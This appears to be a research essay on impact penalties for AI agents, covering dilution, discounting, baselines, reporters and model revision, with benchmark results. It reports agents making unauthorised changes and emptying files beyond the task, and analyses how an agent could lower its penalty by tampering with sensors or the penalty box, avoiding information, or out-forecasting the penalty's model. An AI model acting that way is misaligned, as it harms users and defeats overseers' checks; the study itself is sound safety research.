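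In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the 11 models answered the email and then commented on an internal ticket about the same fault. These agents chose to write the comment and could see the ticket, so a gap in their world models did not cause this side effect. An impact penalty should work well here. If it subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each changed record, the penalty is $\lambda$ for answering the email alone and $2\lambda$ for also commenting on the ticket. The comment adds no reward, so any $\lambda$ above zero favors leaving it out.

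Ambiguous requests are harder for a penalty to handle. If a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan, and two emails from Alice have that subject, the agent should ask which one the user means. But forwarding the wrong email changes as many records as forwarding the right one, so a penalty that counts changes is the same for both. In 192 of the 337 runs with unauthorised changes, the agent made a change when it should have asked a question first.

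It worked better to tell agents to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. In tests on three models, this instruction cut the share of runs with unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but the task completion rate also fell by 13–17 percentage points.

SABench measures whether a change was authorised, not how severe it was, so an unwanted comment counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. People also sometimes disagree about what a request authorises. When three annotators judged 106 changes, they reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times.

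### Commands that do more than the user wanted

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models as coding agents that type commands into a computer. For each task, one program checks whether the agent did what the user asked and another checks for a particular kind of damage. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without appending the same content again if someone runs it twice. The agent prevents the duplication by emptying the source file after copying its contents, though the user never asked it to change that file.

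Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average. They caused the damage while completing 58% of all tasks, and completed only 37% without causing it. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, completing 45% without causing the damage.

These percentages come from tasks selected to elicit damage, so they don't estimate how often agents do damage in everyday use. Chen and colleagues had a language model reword ordinary tasks, making the instructions vaguer or giving the agent more freedom. They kept only versions in which a weaker agent had completed the task and caused the damage, then chose the 150 that other models rated highest for quality. When people reviewed 25 of these, they judged four invalid, for example because the supposed damage was something the user might have wanted. The results do show that models stronger than the ones used to find these tasks still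 cause damage on them, so greater competence at the task hasn't been enough to avoid it.

Most of the damage in the benchmark seems to have been foreseeable. Common types include deleting or emptying files, reaching into folders outside the task, and giving every user of the computer permission to change a file. A coding agent that writes a command to empty a file presumably knows that the file will then be empty. In other cases, the agent would have had to check something first to foresee the damage. For example, one backup script followed a link in a project folder and copied a private file of login details. The agent may not have known where the link led, but it could have found out. Chen and colleagues checked only the final state of the computer, so their tests can't show what an agent expected before it acted.

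In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), Jones, Zhang and colleagues, whose method Chen and colleagues adapted, tried to separate the two by reading the agents' written reasoning. They count cases in which the agent deliberately does something harmful because it has misunderstood what the user wants, and exclude slips such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save". In their example, an agent has to set up a remote-login account with limited privileges. It decides that this requires password login and switches that on for every account on the machine. The agent planned this change, so its model includes it, but the agent doesn't understand that the user would object.

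Jones and colleagues reworded harmless instructions until something went wrong, and got harmful behaviour of this kind from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of their altered operating-system tasks. This figure again comes from a deliberate search for failures, and it relies on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decision.

With this kind of harm, the agent predicts a change that an impact penalty could count, unlike with a hidden workflow. It isn't known whether that would be enough to stop a coding agent.

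*Small agents should know what their tools do* describes another way to determine what an action changes. Designers label each tool by whether it only computes something, reads data, makes a correctable change, or does something irreversible, and they list the records it reads and writes. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. A program can then check a series of actions against the labels without relying on the agent's predictions, and an impact penalty could use the same labels.

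In one set of tests, an untrained model with 4 billion parameters deleted or sent things 94 times without asking the user for confirmation. Training on examples that followed the rules made small models more careful with familiar tools, but this caution carried over only partly to new ones. The paper also cites a survey of 98,291 published tools, in which labels describing a tool's effects were common but too coarse to specify what a call does. A label also covers only the tool's own action. The label for a tool that assigns equipment would list the change to the equipment record but not the change to the user's clearance, because one of the company's own workflows makes that change afterward.

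## Whether a feature in the model also counts in the penalty

Suppose the designers completed the equipment tool's label, so that the agent's model listed the change to the user's clearance as well as the change to the equipment record. They would still have to decide how much each change should count in the penalty. A more detailed model protects the village well only if the penalty uses the model's information about the well and gives it enough weight relative to everything else. Adding detail to the model can make both conditions harder to meet.

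### One well among a million goals

With three auxiliary goals, including one for the well, the pump agent stopped dumping once $\lambda$ exceeded 9. Suppose the designers now use a much richer model and $N$ auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Dumping still destroys only the well goal, so the scaled AUP penalty is

$$\frac{10}{10N} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

Dumping is worth $10 - \lambda/N$ and hauling is worth 7, so the agent hauls only if $\lambda$ exceeds $3N$. This threshold is 9 for three goals and 3 million for a million goals, although the model describes the well just as accurately in both cases.

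The designers can't simply raise $\lambda$ in proportion to $N$, because hauling also changes the goals slightly. Suppose that sending out the truck delays the agent's other actions by one step. At the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used in their gridworlds, every goal falls from 10 to 9.96, so the penalty for hauling is 0.004 however many goals there are. With three goals, the agent hauls at any $\lambda$ between about 9.1 and 1,750. The range narrows as the designers add goals, and with 175 or more, no $\lambda$ makes hauling the best choice. With a million goals, the delay adds 4,000 times as much to the penalty as the poisoned well does.

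Leaving out the division doesn't help, because the ratio stays the same. In a plain sum over a million goals, losing the well adds 10 and the delay adds 40,000.

The penalty depends on the share of goals that a harm affects. If poisoning the well made a tenth of the goals impossible to achieve, the penalty would be 0.1 with ten goals or with a million. Turner and colleagues expect goals to be linked so that one harm affects many of them, which would explain why five random goals were enough in their gridworlds. But harm to a stranger is likely to affect only a small share if few of the agent's goals depend on that person.

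Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one in SafeLife, but this is not clear evidence of dilution. Turner and colleagues averaged the change over the auxiliary rewards, and that average should be about the same size however many rewards there are, provided they are drawn in the same way.

One way to avoid dilution is to use a few goals related to the agent's work. Turner and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with a factory's equipment. When the agent later gets a more ambitious task, it computes the penalty from what it learned about those jobs, so the penalty covers broken vases, messes and damaged equipment. But a factory robot that has never worked with wells will have no goal that depends on one.

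### Taking the largest change instead

Armstrong and Levinstein used the largest change in any feature, not the average, so unchanged features don't lower the penalty for poisoning a well. In the version Naiff and Goel give, where every feature runs from 0 to 1, poisoning the well scores 1 whether the list has three features or a million.

Any trivial feature that moves from 0 to 1 also scores 1. Suppose one feature records whether an odd or even number of trucks has visited the treatment plant. Hauling a load there flips this feature, so hauling and dumping carry the same penalty. The agent then dumps at every $\lambda$ below 10 and does nothing above 10. An action that flips the feature and also poisons every well in the district scores no more than one that only flips the feature.

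Longer lists make such accidents more likely. If a harmless action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of flipping any given feature, and the features are independent, the chance that it flips at least one of a million is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

Features that change by chance can also inflate the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities, so a coin toss with the same odds in both cases adds nothing to their penalty. Naiff and Goel's version averages the largest difference in any one feature between two predicted worlds. If the agent imagines a separate toss in each world, the results differ half the time. With 20 such coins, at least one differs in all but about one case in a million, so the penalty is almost 1 even if the agent does nothing.

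Krakovna described a related problem on AXRP. If there is a 10% chance that someone will come in and eat the sushi, the agent should leave it alone when that person is coming and should not destroy it when they aren't. This requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average. In a simulator, designers can use the same random numbers for the actual and counterfactual worlds, but Krakovna didn't know how to do this in the real world.

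Naiff and Goel discuss Armstrong's example of an AI that slightly shifts the planets' orbits. The AI predicts the change correctly, but the problem is how it measures impact. The Earth has about 15 trillion times the combined mass of all living people. If impact is mass multiplied by distance, moving the Earth by one metre counts as much as moving everyone alive more than three times as far as Neptune. Killing everyone without moving them would add almost nothing to the penalty, and an agent with this penalty might even do so to correct the orbits.

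### Weights that depend on what people value

Krakovna and colleagues give a general formula that includes both relative reachability and attainable utility:

$$\text{Penalty} = \sum_x w_x\, f\left(V_x(s_t^b) - V_x(s_t)\right).$$

Here $x$ ranges over the states or goals that the agent keeps track of, and $V_x$ is how well the agent could do at $x$. The function $f$ determines whether gains count as well as losses, and $w_x$ is the weight given to $x$. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues point out that people value being able to reach some states much more than others, and they suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

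Weights can undo the dilution of a single well. Suppose the weights add up to 1, and the agent measures each change as a share of the goal's baseline value. If the well has weight $w$, dumping scores $w$, while the delay caused by hauling still scores 0.004. If $w$ is above about 0.0057, some $\lambda$ makes the agent haul, no matter how many other goals there are. But fewer than 175 goals can have that much weight, and the district has 1,000 wells. To protect them all, the designers also need to make the delay count for less. They could ignore any change below 1%, for example, but then the agent could do a lot of damage in small enough steps.

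So the designers need a common scale for very different things, and they need to know which small changes are harmless. Physical facts don't always settle this. On AXRP, Krakovna mentioned another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but people might if it is special in some way. She had doubts about the example but agreed with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and neutral about values.

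If designers have to teach the agent something about human values anyway, they might as well teach it all of them and drop the penalty. Krakovna's reason for keeping a separate impact measure, which she said she wasn't very certain about, is that people may find it easier to interpret. They could see which part of the reward is meant to keep the agent's impact low, even if that part was learned from human preferences.

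Naiff and Goel think impact may also be easier to learn than values, because the measure has to be accurate mainly for low-impact actions. For other actions, it only has to deter the agent. They add that overstating an impact is safer than understating it, because it makes the agent more cautious. This is true when the alternative is doing nothing, but overstating the impact of hauling makes the pump agent more likely to dump.

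Naiff and Goel also expect people to agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler, they suggest, would both have considered the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people do disagree, they propose counting an action as impactful if anyone thinks it is. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the impacts that two people see in an action, the agent uses the larger:

$$d_{A,B} = \max(d_A, d_B).$$

This is prudent with two people, but with a million it resembles taking the largest change among a million features, because someone is likely to see a serious impact in almost anything the agent does.

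### Finding the village in a learned model

Designers can give the well a weight only if they can find it in the model. A model written by hand might have a variable called "well is clean", but a learned model may consist of thousands of unlabelled numbers, with its information about the village spread across many of them.

If the designers ignored the question of labels and penalised any change in those numbers, the penalty would depend on each number's scale, which is arbitrary. Suppose one number carries information about the well and another about traffic, and that dumping changes the first by 0.1 while hauling changes the second by 0.5. Another model might store the first number at ten times the size and divide it by ten whenever it uses it. The two models make identical predictions, but hauling has the larger impact in the first model and dumping in the second.

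An agent can know a great deal about the villagers without storing that knowledge as large values, so the knowledge it needs for prediction doesn't determine how far apart two situations are in its representation. This is a problem for Ricardo Meneghin's argument, in a comment on TurnTrout's essay, that an agent dangerous to people must give them a lot of weight in its representation.

On AXRP, Krakovna said she hoped designers could describe the world using features an agent learns while doing jobs for people. A household robot, for example, might learn to represent separate objects and tell a green vase from a red one. She wanted the description to be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that people care about. She hadn't tried to build such a system and didn't know how difficult it would be.

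Armstrong and Levinstein could define features without finding them inside the AI's model. For example, they could define the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange as whatever signal comes out of a particular wire. The wire would carry something else in a world with no stock exchange, but they accepted this because they only wanted enough varied features to make large changes difficult. For the well, the equivalent is the signal from a water sensor, which an agent can keep steady either by keeping the water clean or by tampering with the sensor.

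Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this kind of failure in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may then contain the information that something has gone wrong, even though the cameras don't show it. They ask how to train a second system, called a reporter, to answer questions truthfully using the model's internal numbers.

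For the pump agent, the designers might train a reporter on cases in which inspectors can tell whether the well is clean. A reporter could get all of these cases right either by translating the model's own information about the water or by working out what an inspector would conclude from the sensors. These two kinds of reporter give different answers only when the inspector would be wrong. Suppose the waste poisons the well without affecting the sensors, and the model predicts this. With three goals, the penalty for dumping is then 1/3 if the reporter is the first kind and zero if it is the second.

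The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Training may favour the wrong reporter, because imitating an inspector can be much simpler than translating a model unlike any that people use. One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the model's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains that a reporter can earn this reward by using the model's internal numbers to pick at random one of the situations that fit what the inspector sees, then answering as if that situation were real. Its answers would then vary with the model's state without revealing what the model predicts.

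Researchers recovered particular facts from models in 2025 and 2026. Zhang's probes located the paddle in Breakout, Tan and colleagues partly recovered the stiffness of objects, and Richens and colleagues reconstructed transition probabilities from an agent's choices. This helps designers who already know what they want to protect. However, the researchers chose the facts in advance, and those who fitted probes had correct answers from a game or simulator, whereas the two reporters differ only where the people supplying the answers are mistaken.

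Designers could stage such cases, for example by secretly putting a harmless dye in the well, and train the reporter on what they know rather than on what an inspector would conclude. That would rule out a reporter that imitates the inspector, but not one that imitates the better-informed designers, who can also be wrong.

### When the model is revised

Even if the designers find the numbers that represent the well, they may lose track of them when the agent learns more about the world. This is a version of a problem that *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes. An agent's ontology is the set of states and things it uses to describe the world. If the agent adopts a new ontology but its goal refers to the old one, the goal may no longer be well defined.

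De Blanc's solution is, roughly, to compare how the states in each model respond to the agent's actions and use this to match every new state $x$ with an old state $\psi(x)$. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is

$$U'(x) = U(\psi(x)).$$

Because of this, an impact penalty can still miss harms that the old model left out. Suppose the pump agent's old model described the well water as either clear or cloudy, and one auxiliary goal was to keep it clear. Filtering the water made it clear. The agent then learns about a dissolved poison that the filter doesn't remove, so its new model has four states: clear or cloudy, each with or without poison. The filter affects clear water the same way whether or not it is poisoned, so the method matches both clear states with the old state "clear". The goal therefore gives both the same score, and adding poison to clear water adds no penalty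 under this goal, even though the new model represents the poison.

In the comments on TurnTrout's essay, one reader was less worried about such changes and wrote that concepts like "cat" and "vase" simply get translated. Another reader gave an example in which translation was not enough. Landowners' rights once extended upwards indefinitely, which caused no difficulty until people could fly. A literal translation of those rights would have made ordinary flights a trespass, so people revised the concept of ownership to suit their other values. An agent revising its measure of impact would need to make similar judgements.

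Naiff and Goel use "model splintering", a term Armstrong introduced in 2020, for concepts that break up when a model becomes more detailed. They suggest, among other things, training the world model first and then training a separate classifier on people's ratings of how impactful different outcomes are. If this second stage leaves the world model unchanged, the concept of impact can't splinter while the classifier is learning it.

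The protection lasts only until someone updates the world model. If the agent later learns about a leak, the designers have to check that the classifier still works with the new description. Like the inspectors, the raters can judge only the outcomes they know about. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent may learn to manipulate the check or exploit its errors.

### Models that make the penalty small

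Revisions may also be biased towards models in which the agent appears to do little harm. Naiff and Goel warn of this, but in their version of the long list of features they assume that the agent won't tamper with its model. Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the same danger, and weren't fully reassured by the argument that an agent committed to low impact will make sure its future versions share the commitment. If the designers define the penalty's probabilities as the output of a particular box, the agent can physically alter the box. If they don't carefully specify how the box gets its inputs, the agent can alter those instead.

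Training could produce a world model that omits a harm even if the agent never plans to deceive itself. Suppose training adjusts the world model, as well as the rest of the agent, to raise the penalised reward. With three goals and $\lambda = 12$, dumping scores $10 - 4 = 6$ under a model that includes the leak, so the agent hauls instead and scores 7. Under a model that omits the leak, the agent dumps and scores 10. Training therefore favours the second model by 3 points a load, unless it also penalises wrong predictions about the well by at least that much.

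Turner and colleagues avoided this in SafeLife by keeping the network that estimates the auxiliary values fixed while the agent learned from the penalised reward, so the agent could not lower its penalty by changing the network. But a fixed network can't learn about effects that were absent from its training.

Even if the agent's method of learning is fixed, the penalty may still reward ignorance. AUP compares expected values, so possible gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose the pump agent can divert a stream, and thinks this is equally likely to raise the value of the well goal from 10 to 15 or lower it to 5. The expected value stays at 10, so the penalty is zero. A survey in the station's files would show which outcome to expect. Once the agent has read it, the expected value changes by 5, up or down, and the penalty for diverting the stream is 5/30, or 2 points at $\lambda = 12$. An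 agent that intends to divert the stream and plans ahead therefore has a reason not to read the survey.

In general, if $\Delta$ is the change in a goal's value,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\right| \le \mathbb{E}\left[|\Delta|\right].$$

AUP uses the left side. Armstrong and Levinstein welcomed a similar effect of uncertainty for chaotic processes such as the weather, which the AI can't predict anyway. The survey is different because the agent could read it. Designers can remove the incentive to leave it unread by using the right side, which measures the change separately in each possible case and then averages the results. The penalty for diverting the stream is then 5/30 whether or not the agent reads the survey. But the average includes only the possibilities that the agent considers, so the penalty is still zero for a leak to which it gives no probability.

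## Whether a penalty can register distant and slow harms

Slow and distant harms are the hardest cases for an impact penalty, because the damage never appears in the agent's own observations and nobody complains until long after the action, when the agent may have finished its task. A leak that the agent considers impossible adds nothing to the penalty, but even a leak it is certain of may add almost nothing if the waste takes ten years to reach a well.

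### What a discount factor does to ten years

Suppose the pump agent acts once a day and its model includes the leak, down to the day the poison will arrive. It has three auxiliary goals, one of them clean water in the well, and each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Dumping today leaves the well clean for 3,650 days and poisoned from then on. The well goal keeps the reward from the first ten years and loses the rest, which makes up a fraction $\gamma^{3650}$ of its value. The scaled AUP penalty is therefore

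$$\frac{10\,\gamma^{3650}}{30} = \frac{\gamma^{3650}}{3}.$$

Dumping earns 3 points more than hauling, so the agent hauls only if $\lambda$ exceeds $9/\gamma^{3650}$. If the poison arrived at once, any $\lambda$ above 9 would be enough.

| Daily discount factor | Weight of a harm ten years away | $\lambda$ needed before the agent hauls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | About $10^{-16}$ | About $8 \times 10^{16}$ |
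| 0.996 | About 0.0000004 | About 20 million |
| 0.999 | About 0.026 | About 350 |
| 0.9999 | About 0.69 | About 13 |

At 0.99, the loss is too small for the 32-bit numbers that many neural networks use, so the computer would store the goal's value as exactly 10 whether or not the agent dumps.

The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. An agent that acts once a minute takes about 5.3 million steps in ten years, and with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, the weight of the poisoned well is about $10^{-2284}$. To bring the weight back to 0.026, its designers would need a discount factor of about 0.9999993.

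Designers can give the penalty its own discount factor. Relative reachability already has one, and in 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tested it at 0.99 and with no discounting. But a value that covers the next ten years is only as accurate as the forecast it is based on, and an agent that learns values by trial and error needs ten years of real or simulated experience before the leak affects any of those values. Removing the discount would also give full weight to trivial effects in the distant future, such as a shift in the planets' orbits a billion years from now.

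Penalties on the agent's own abilities discount distant harms much as they discount delayed ones. If an auxiliary goal rewards fetching clean water and the well is 400 steps away, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the reward to about 1.8% of its full amount. Poisoning that well therefore hardly changes what the agent can attain.

If a goal rewards the agent when the distant well is clean, whether or not the agent ever goes there, the reward isn't discounted for travel time. So a designer who thinks of a faraway place can protect it by adding a goal about it. This doesn't help with slow harms, because under any goal the agent discounts rewards for clean water in the next decade.

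### A lake and a model that rounds

A model can also lose a slow harm through coarse-graining. Suppose a factory agent's discharge raises the pollution in a lake each month by 0.2% of its starting level, and nothing removes the pollution. After 120 months, pollution is 24% higher. If the agent's model only resolves changes of at least 1% of the starting level, it can't represent a single month's increase.

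If the model rounds the level it stores, it loses the rise. It adds 0.2 to 100, stores 100 and starts the next month from 100 again, so it predicts an unchanged lake however many months it simulates. Measuring the real lake every month helps only partly. The reading reaches 101 in the third month, but a step-by-step baseline then uses 101 as the starting level for both acting and doing nothing, so the earlier rise isn't counted. A baseline that runs from the first day would reveal the difference, which reaches 24 points by the end, but the agent predicted none of it and so had no reason to hold back.

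The model may instead store the exact level and round only when it compares two levels. If it rounds the difference, 0.2 becomes 0 every month. If it rounds each level before subtracting, the difference is 0 in most months. But in the month when the discharge takes the lake from 100.4 to 100.6, the model compares 100 with 101 and counts a full point. A jump like this occurs once every five months, so the total is 24, which is correct.

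| What the model rounds | Sum of monthly penalties, step-by-step baseline | Deviation after 120 months, baseline from the first day |
|---|---|---|
| The stored level, with no measurements | 0 | 0 |
| The stored level, with a measurement each month | 0 | 24, but unforeseen |
| Only the difference between two levels | 0 | 24 |
| Only the two levels, before subtraction | 24 | 24 |

Looking further ahead doesn't fix the step-by-step baseline in the third row, because one month's discharge followed by years of inaction still leaves the lake just 0.2 above where it would have been. The agent has to compare a whole plan, 120 months of discharge, with 120 months of doing nothing. Naiff and Goel describe a compromise of this kind, in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed window and compares it with inaction over the same period. This still misses whatever happens after the window.

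Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that continuous variables "will need a sensible binning". Small steps are less of a problem for their penalty than for a plain difference, because their penalty compares probabilities. If the AI thinks the lake is equally likely to be anywhere between 99.5 and 100.5, one month's discharge gives the lake a 20% chance of reading 101, and the penalty is 0.2. But a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Measured from the first day, the penalty reaches that limit after five months, so on this feature a rise of 24% gets the same penalty as a rise of 1%.

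### Simulating futures in which the agent does nothing more

The standard repair for delayed effects is the inaction rollout, with its two simulated futures in which the agent stays idle. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that this misses effects that occur after that step, and proposed comparing all later steps. If $s_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ further steps of doing nothing, and $V_x$ is how well the agent could do at $x$, each future has the rollout value

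$$RV_x = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x(s_{t+k}).$$

The penalty is based on the differences between the two futures' rollout values. With relative reachability, all the comparisons from day 3,650 onwards have a combined weight of $\gamma^{3650}$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the poisoned well adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if the simulation includes it in full detail.

Relative reachability can sometimes penalize a slow harm on the first day by penalizing its cause. Suppose the model records whether the ground under the pit is clean and whether the well is clean, which gives four states. Suppose also that nobody can remove the waste and that there is no discount on reachability. Dumping the waste makes the state with clean ground and a clean well unreachable at once, so the penalty is immediately 1/4, even though the poison will take ten years to reach the well.

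The weakness is that a pit connected to no well gets the same 1/4. The scores of the two pits differ only once the simulation reaches the day of the poisoning, when the loss at the dangerous pit rises to 1/2. A model that includes neither the ground nor the leak registers nothing, however far ahead it simulates.

### A door left open

Rollouts also fail in a way unrelated to discounting. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the door to leave the house and go to the store. The agent should close the door behind it, because otherwise the wind will knock over a vase.

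Suppose the broken vase counts as an impact of 1, $\lambda$ is 10 and closing the door loses the agent 1 point because of the time it takes. With a step-by-step baseline and rollouts, the agent loses 10 points when it opens the door, whatever it does next, because the simulated future contains a broken vase. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door loses the agent 1 point, and another 10 if the penalty counts changes in both directions, as AUP does. The agent therefore leaves the door open. A baseline that runs from the start compares the result with a house whose door never opened. The agent then loses 10 points if it leaves the door open and 1 if it closes it, so it closes the door.

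This matters more for slow harms than for vases, because the delay leaves time to prevent the damage. On AXRP, Krakovna and Daniel Filan discussed his test case of an agent that builds a nuclear power plant and ought to clean up the resulting pollution. She considered it equivalent to the door example. Likewise, if a closed road forces the pump agent to use the pit for a month, it has ten years to dig the waste out. A step-by-step baseline penalizes the agent for the poisoned well on the day it dumps the waste, and gives it no reason to dig the waste out afterward.

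Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, although it brings back the offsetting problem, in which an agent rescues a vase and then breaks it. They suggested using the task reward to prevent this, by rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. Filan doubted that this would work for larger tasks. If an agent finds a cure for cancer, people live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, and it seems very hard to write a reward that covers every good consequence. Krakovna agreed that it was difficult and said she had no good answer.

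She suggested restarting the baseline whenever the agent completes its task. This has the same problem as the door example, because a harm already on its way becomes part of the new default. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), a post she published as Vika, therefore adds a rollout at each restart.

A baseline from the start also requires the model to make accurate predictions over long periods. After ten years, the factory agent has to compare the real lake with a simulated one that it never polluted. Suppose nearby farms add another 0.3 points a month and the model doesn't include them. The real lake is then at 160 and the simulated one at 100, so the agent gets a penalty for 60 points of pollution when it caused 24. If the model instead wrongly expects the farms to add 0.5 points a month, the simulated lake is also at 160 and the agent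 gets no penalty.

The gridworld experiments in the 2020 paper show how easily an agent can get this wrong. The agent estimated the baseline from its own experience of waiting and assumed that nothing would change wherever it had never waited. This worked about as well as an exact baseline in those small worlds. It is a bad assumption for a lake, but a single day of waiting would seem to confirm it. The researchers worked through the door example on paper but did not include it in their experiments.

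### Delay in learned models

A learned model can sometimes account for a slow process it doesn't observe directly. In Aceso Under Glass' *Chaos Theory in Ecology*, Tanya Rogers explains that ecologists can substitute past values of the variables they measure for the ones they don't, because missing variables leave a kind of memory in the system. Several years of fish catches might carry information about pollution that nobody measured. This supports the optimists about learned models only where the pollution affects something in the agent's data, and the stranger's illness may leave no trace in the records of a pumping station.

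Even a model that has learned the process must simulate far ahead to predict the harm, and its errors accumulate as it does. *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, measured both effects by delaying the reward in a game. The table gives the share of games won for three lengths of simulated future.

| Extra delay, in steps | 3 steps ahead | 8 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
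| 0 | 83.4% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 55.3% | 71.5% | 69.1% |
| 12 | 26.5% | 39.5% | 31.2% |

Longer delays called for longer simulations, but at a delay of 12 steps, simulating 10 steps ahead gave worse results than simulating 8. The model's error in that setting was 0.02 at one step ahead and 0.45 at ten. These are small learned models in a game, and a well-understood process such as groundwater flow may be easier to project. However, simulating ten years in daily steps would take about 3,650 steps, far more than ten.

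Training rarely supplies the missing information, because slow outcomes produce little feedback. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how language models learn which of their actions led to a result, notes that the main methods become less effective when the consequences of an early decision appear only many turns later. Developers then tend to train on signals that arrive sooner. *Position* (2026) argues that training uses stand-ins such as engagement for users' well-being, because well-being changes slowly and is hard to observe at scale. A penalty learned from these faster signals would also lack information about slow harms.

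*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) contains the most direct test of current agents. Each agent spends 90 simulated days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler. If it delivers too little to a restaurant or caterer, that customer orders less in later weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of the customer's orders. The agent can prevent this by paying for emergency supplies. The sales records also leave out shoppers who left without buying, so they don't show the sales lost to empty shelves.

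Only three of 16 models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs by nine models in which customers reacted to shortages. In 69 of them (21.4%), the agent wrote down that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders, but it also protected all six customers within three days in only 12 runs (3.7% of the 323). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it in time.

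The 3.7% figure makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were, since it leaves out protection that an agent switched on at the start, and two of the models had protected all or nearly all their customers by day 14. But the task was much easier than the lake case, because the harm showed up in the agent's own order book within weeks and reduced the profit it was supposed to earn, while an agent that pollutes a lake gets no such signal.

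Training on past runs helped a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B. On a business it had not seen, the share of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%, although its recognition that empty shelves hide demand hardly changed. So the training mostly made it act more consistently. An impact penalty could help in a similar way by penalizing a harm the agent already predicts, but only if the prediction is in the model that computes the penalty and not just in the agent's notes.

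### Storms that no model can trace to one action

Some remote effects should add nothing to a penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but countless other small things could have swung the same election, so they propose counting only predictable changes. In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger may alter the weather, which may delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born.

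These effects are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An error of one part in a million grows as large as the quantity being forecast after 20 doublings, or 40 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Beyond the forecast's range, the agent predicts the same outcome whether or not it lifts the finger, so a penalty that compares the two predictions is zero.

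The penalty for moving a finger should be zero even if the movement contributes to a storm next year, since almost any action changes next year's weather somehow. But the penalty is also zero for a leak that the agent's model leaves out. It doesn't distinguish effects that nobody could foresee from effects that this agent failed to foresee. The only way to tell them apart is to ask whether a better model would help. It would help with the leak, because a hydrologist could use dye to trace the water from the pit to the well, but no instrument could trace the storm to one finger.

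AI Impacts, a research group, points out that a chaotic process can also have predictable statistics. Suppose an agent drains a marsh and raises a town's chance of flooding from 1% to 2% a year. Nobody could blame any particular flood on the agent, but the harm is predictable and a penalty should count it. Whether it does depends on which features the penalty measures. If the feature is a flood in one given year, draining the marsh raises its probability by 0.01. If the feature is at least one flood in 50 years, the probability rises from about 0.39 to 0.64, a difference of roughly 0.24.

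Filan raised a harder case on AXRP. A butterfly that changes the weather by accident shouldn't count as having a side effect, but an AI that deliberately sends a hurricane into a city should. Counting only predictable effects separates the two, because an agent that steers a storm has to predict where it will go. Steering storms may become possible. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes that small, well-timed disturbances could divert dangerous weather. However, the evidence comes from a highly simplified model of the atmosphere, and calculating such disturbances in a full model is not yet practical.

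The separation works only if the penalty uses forecasts at least as good as the ones the agent plans with. According to Eos' *AI meets its match the butterfly effect*, small disturbances grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in the real atmosphere. If designers computed the penalty with such a model while the agent planned with a more accurate one, the agent could send the hurricane into the city and be penalized for little more than the first disturbance.
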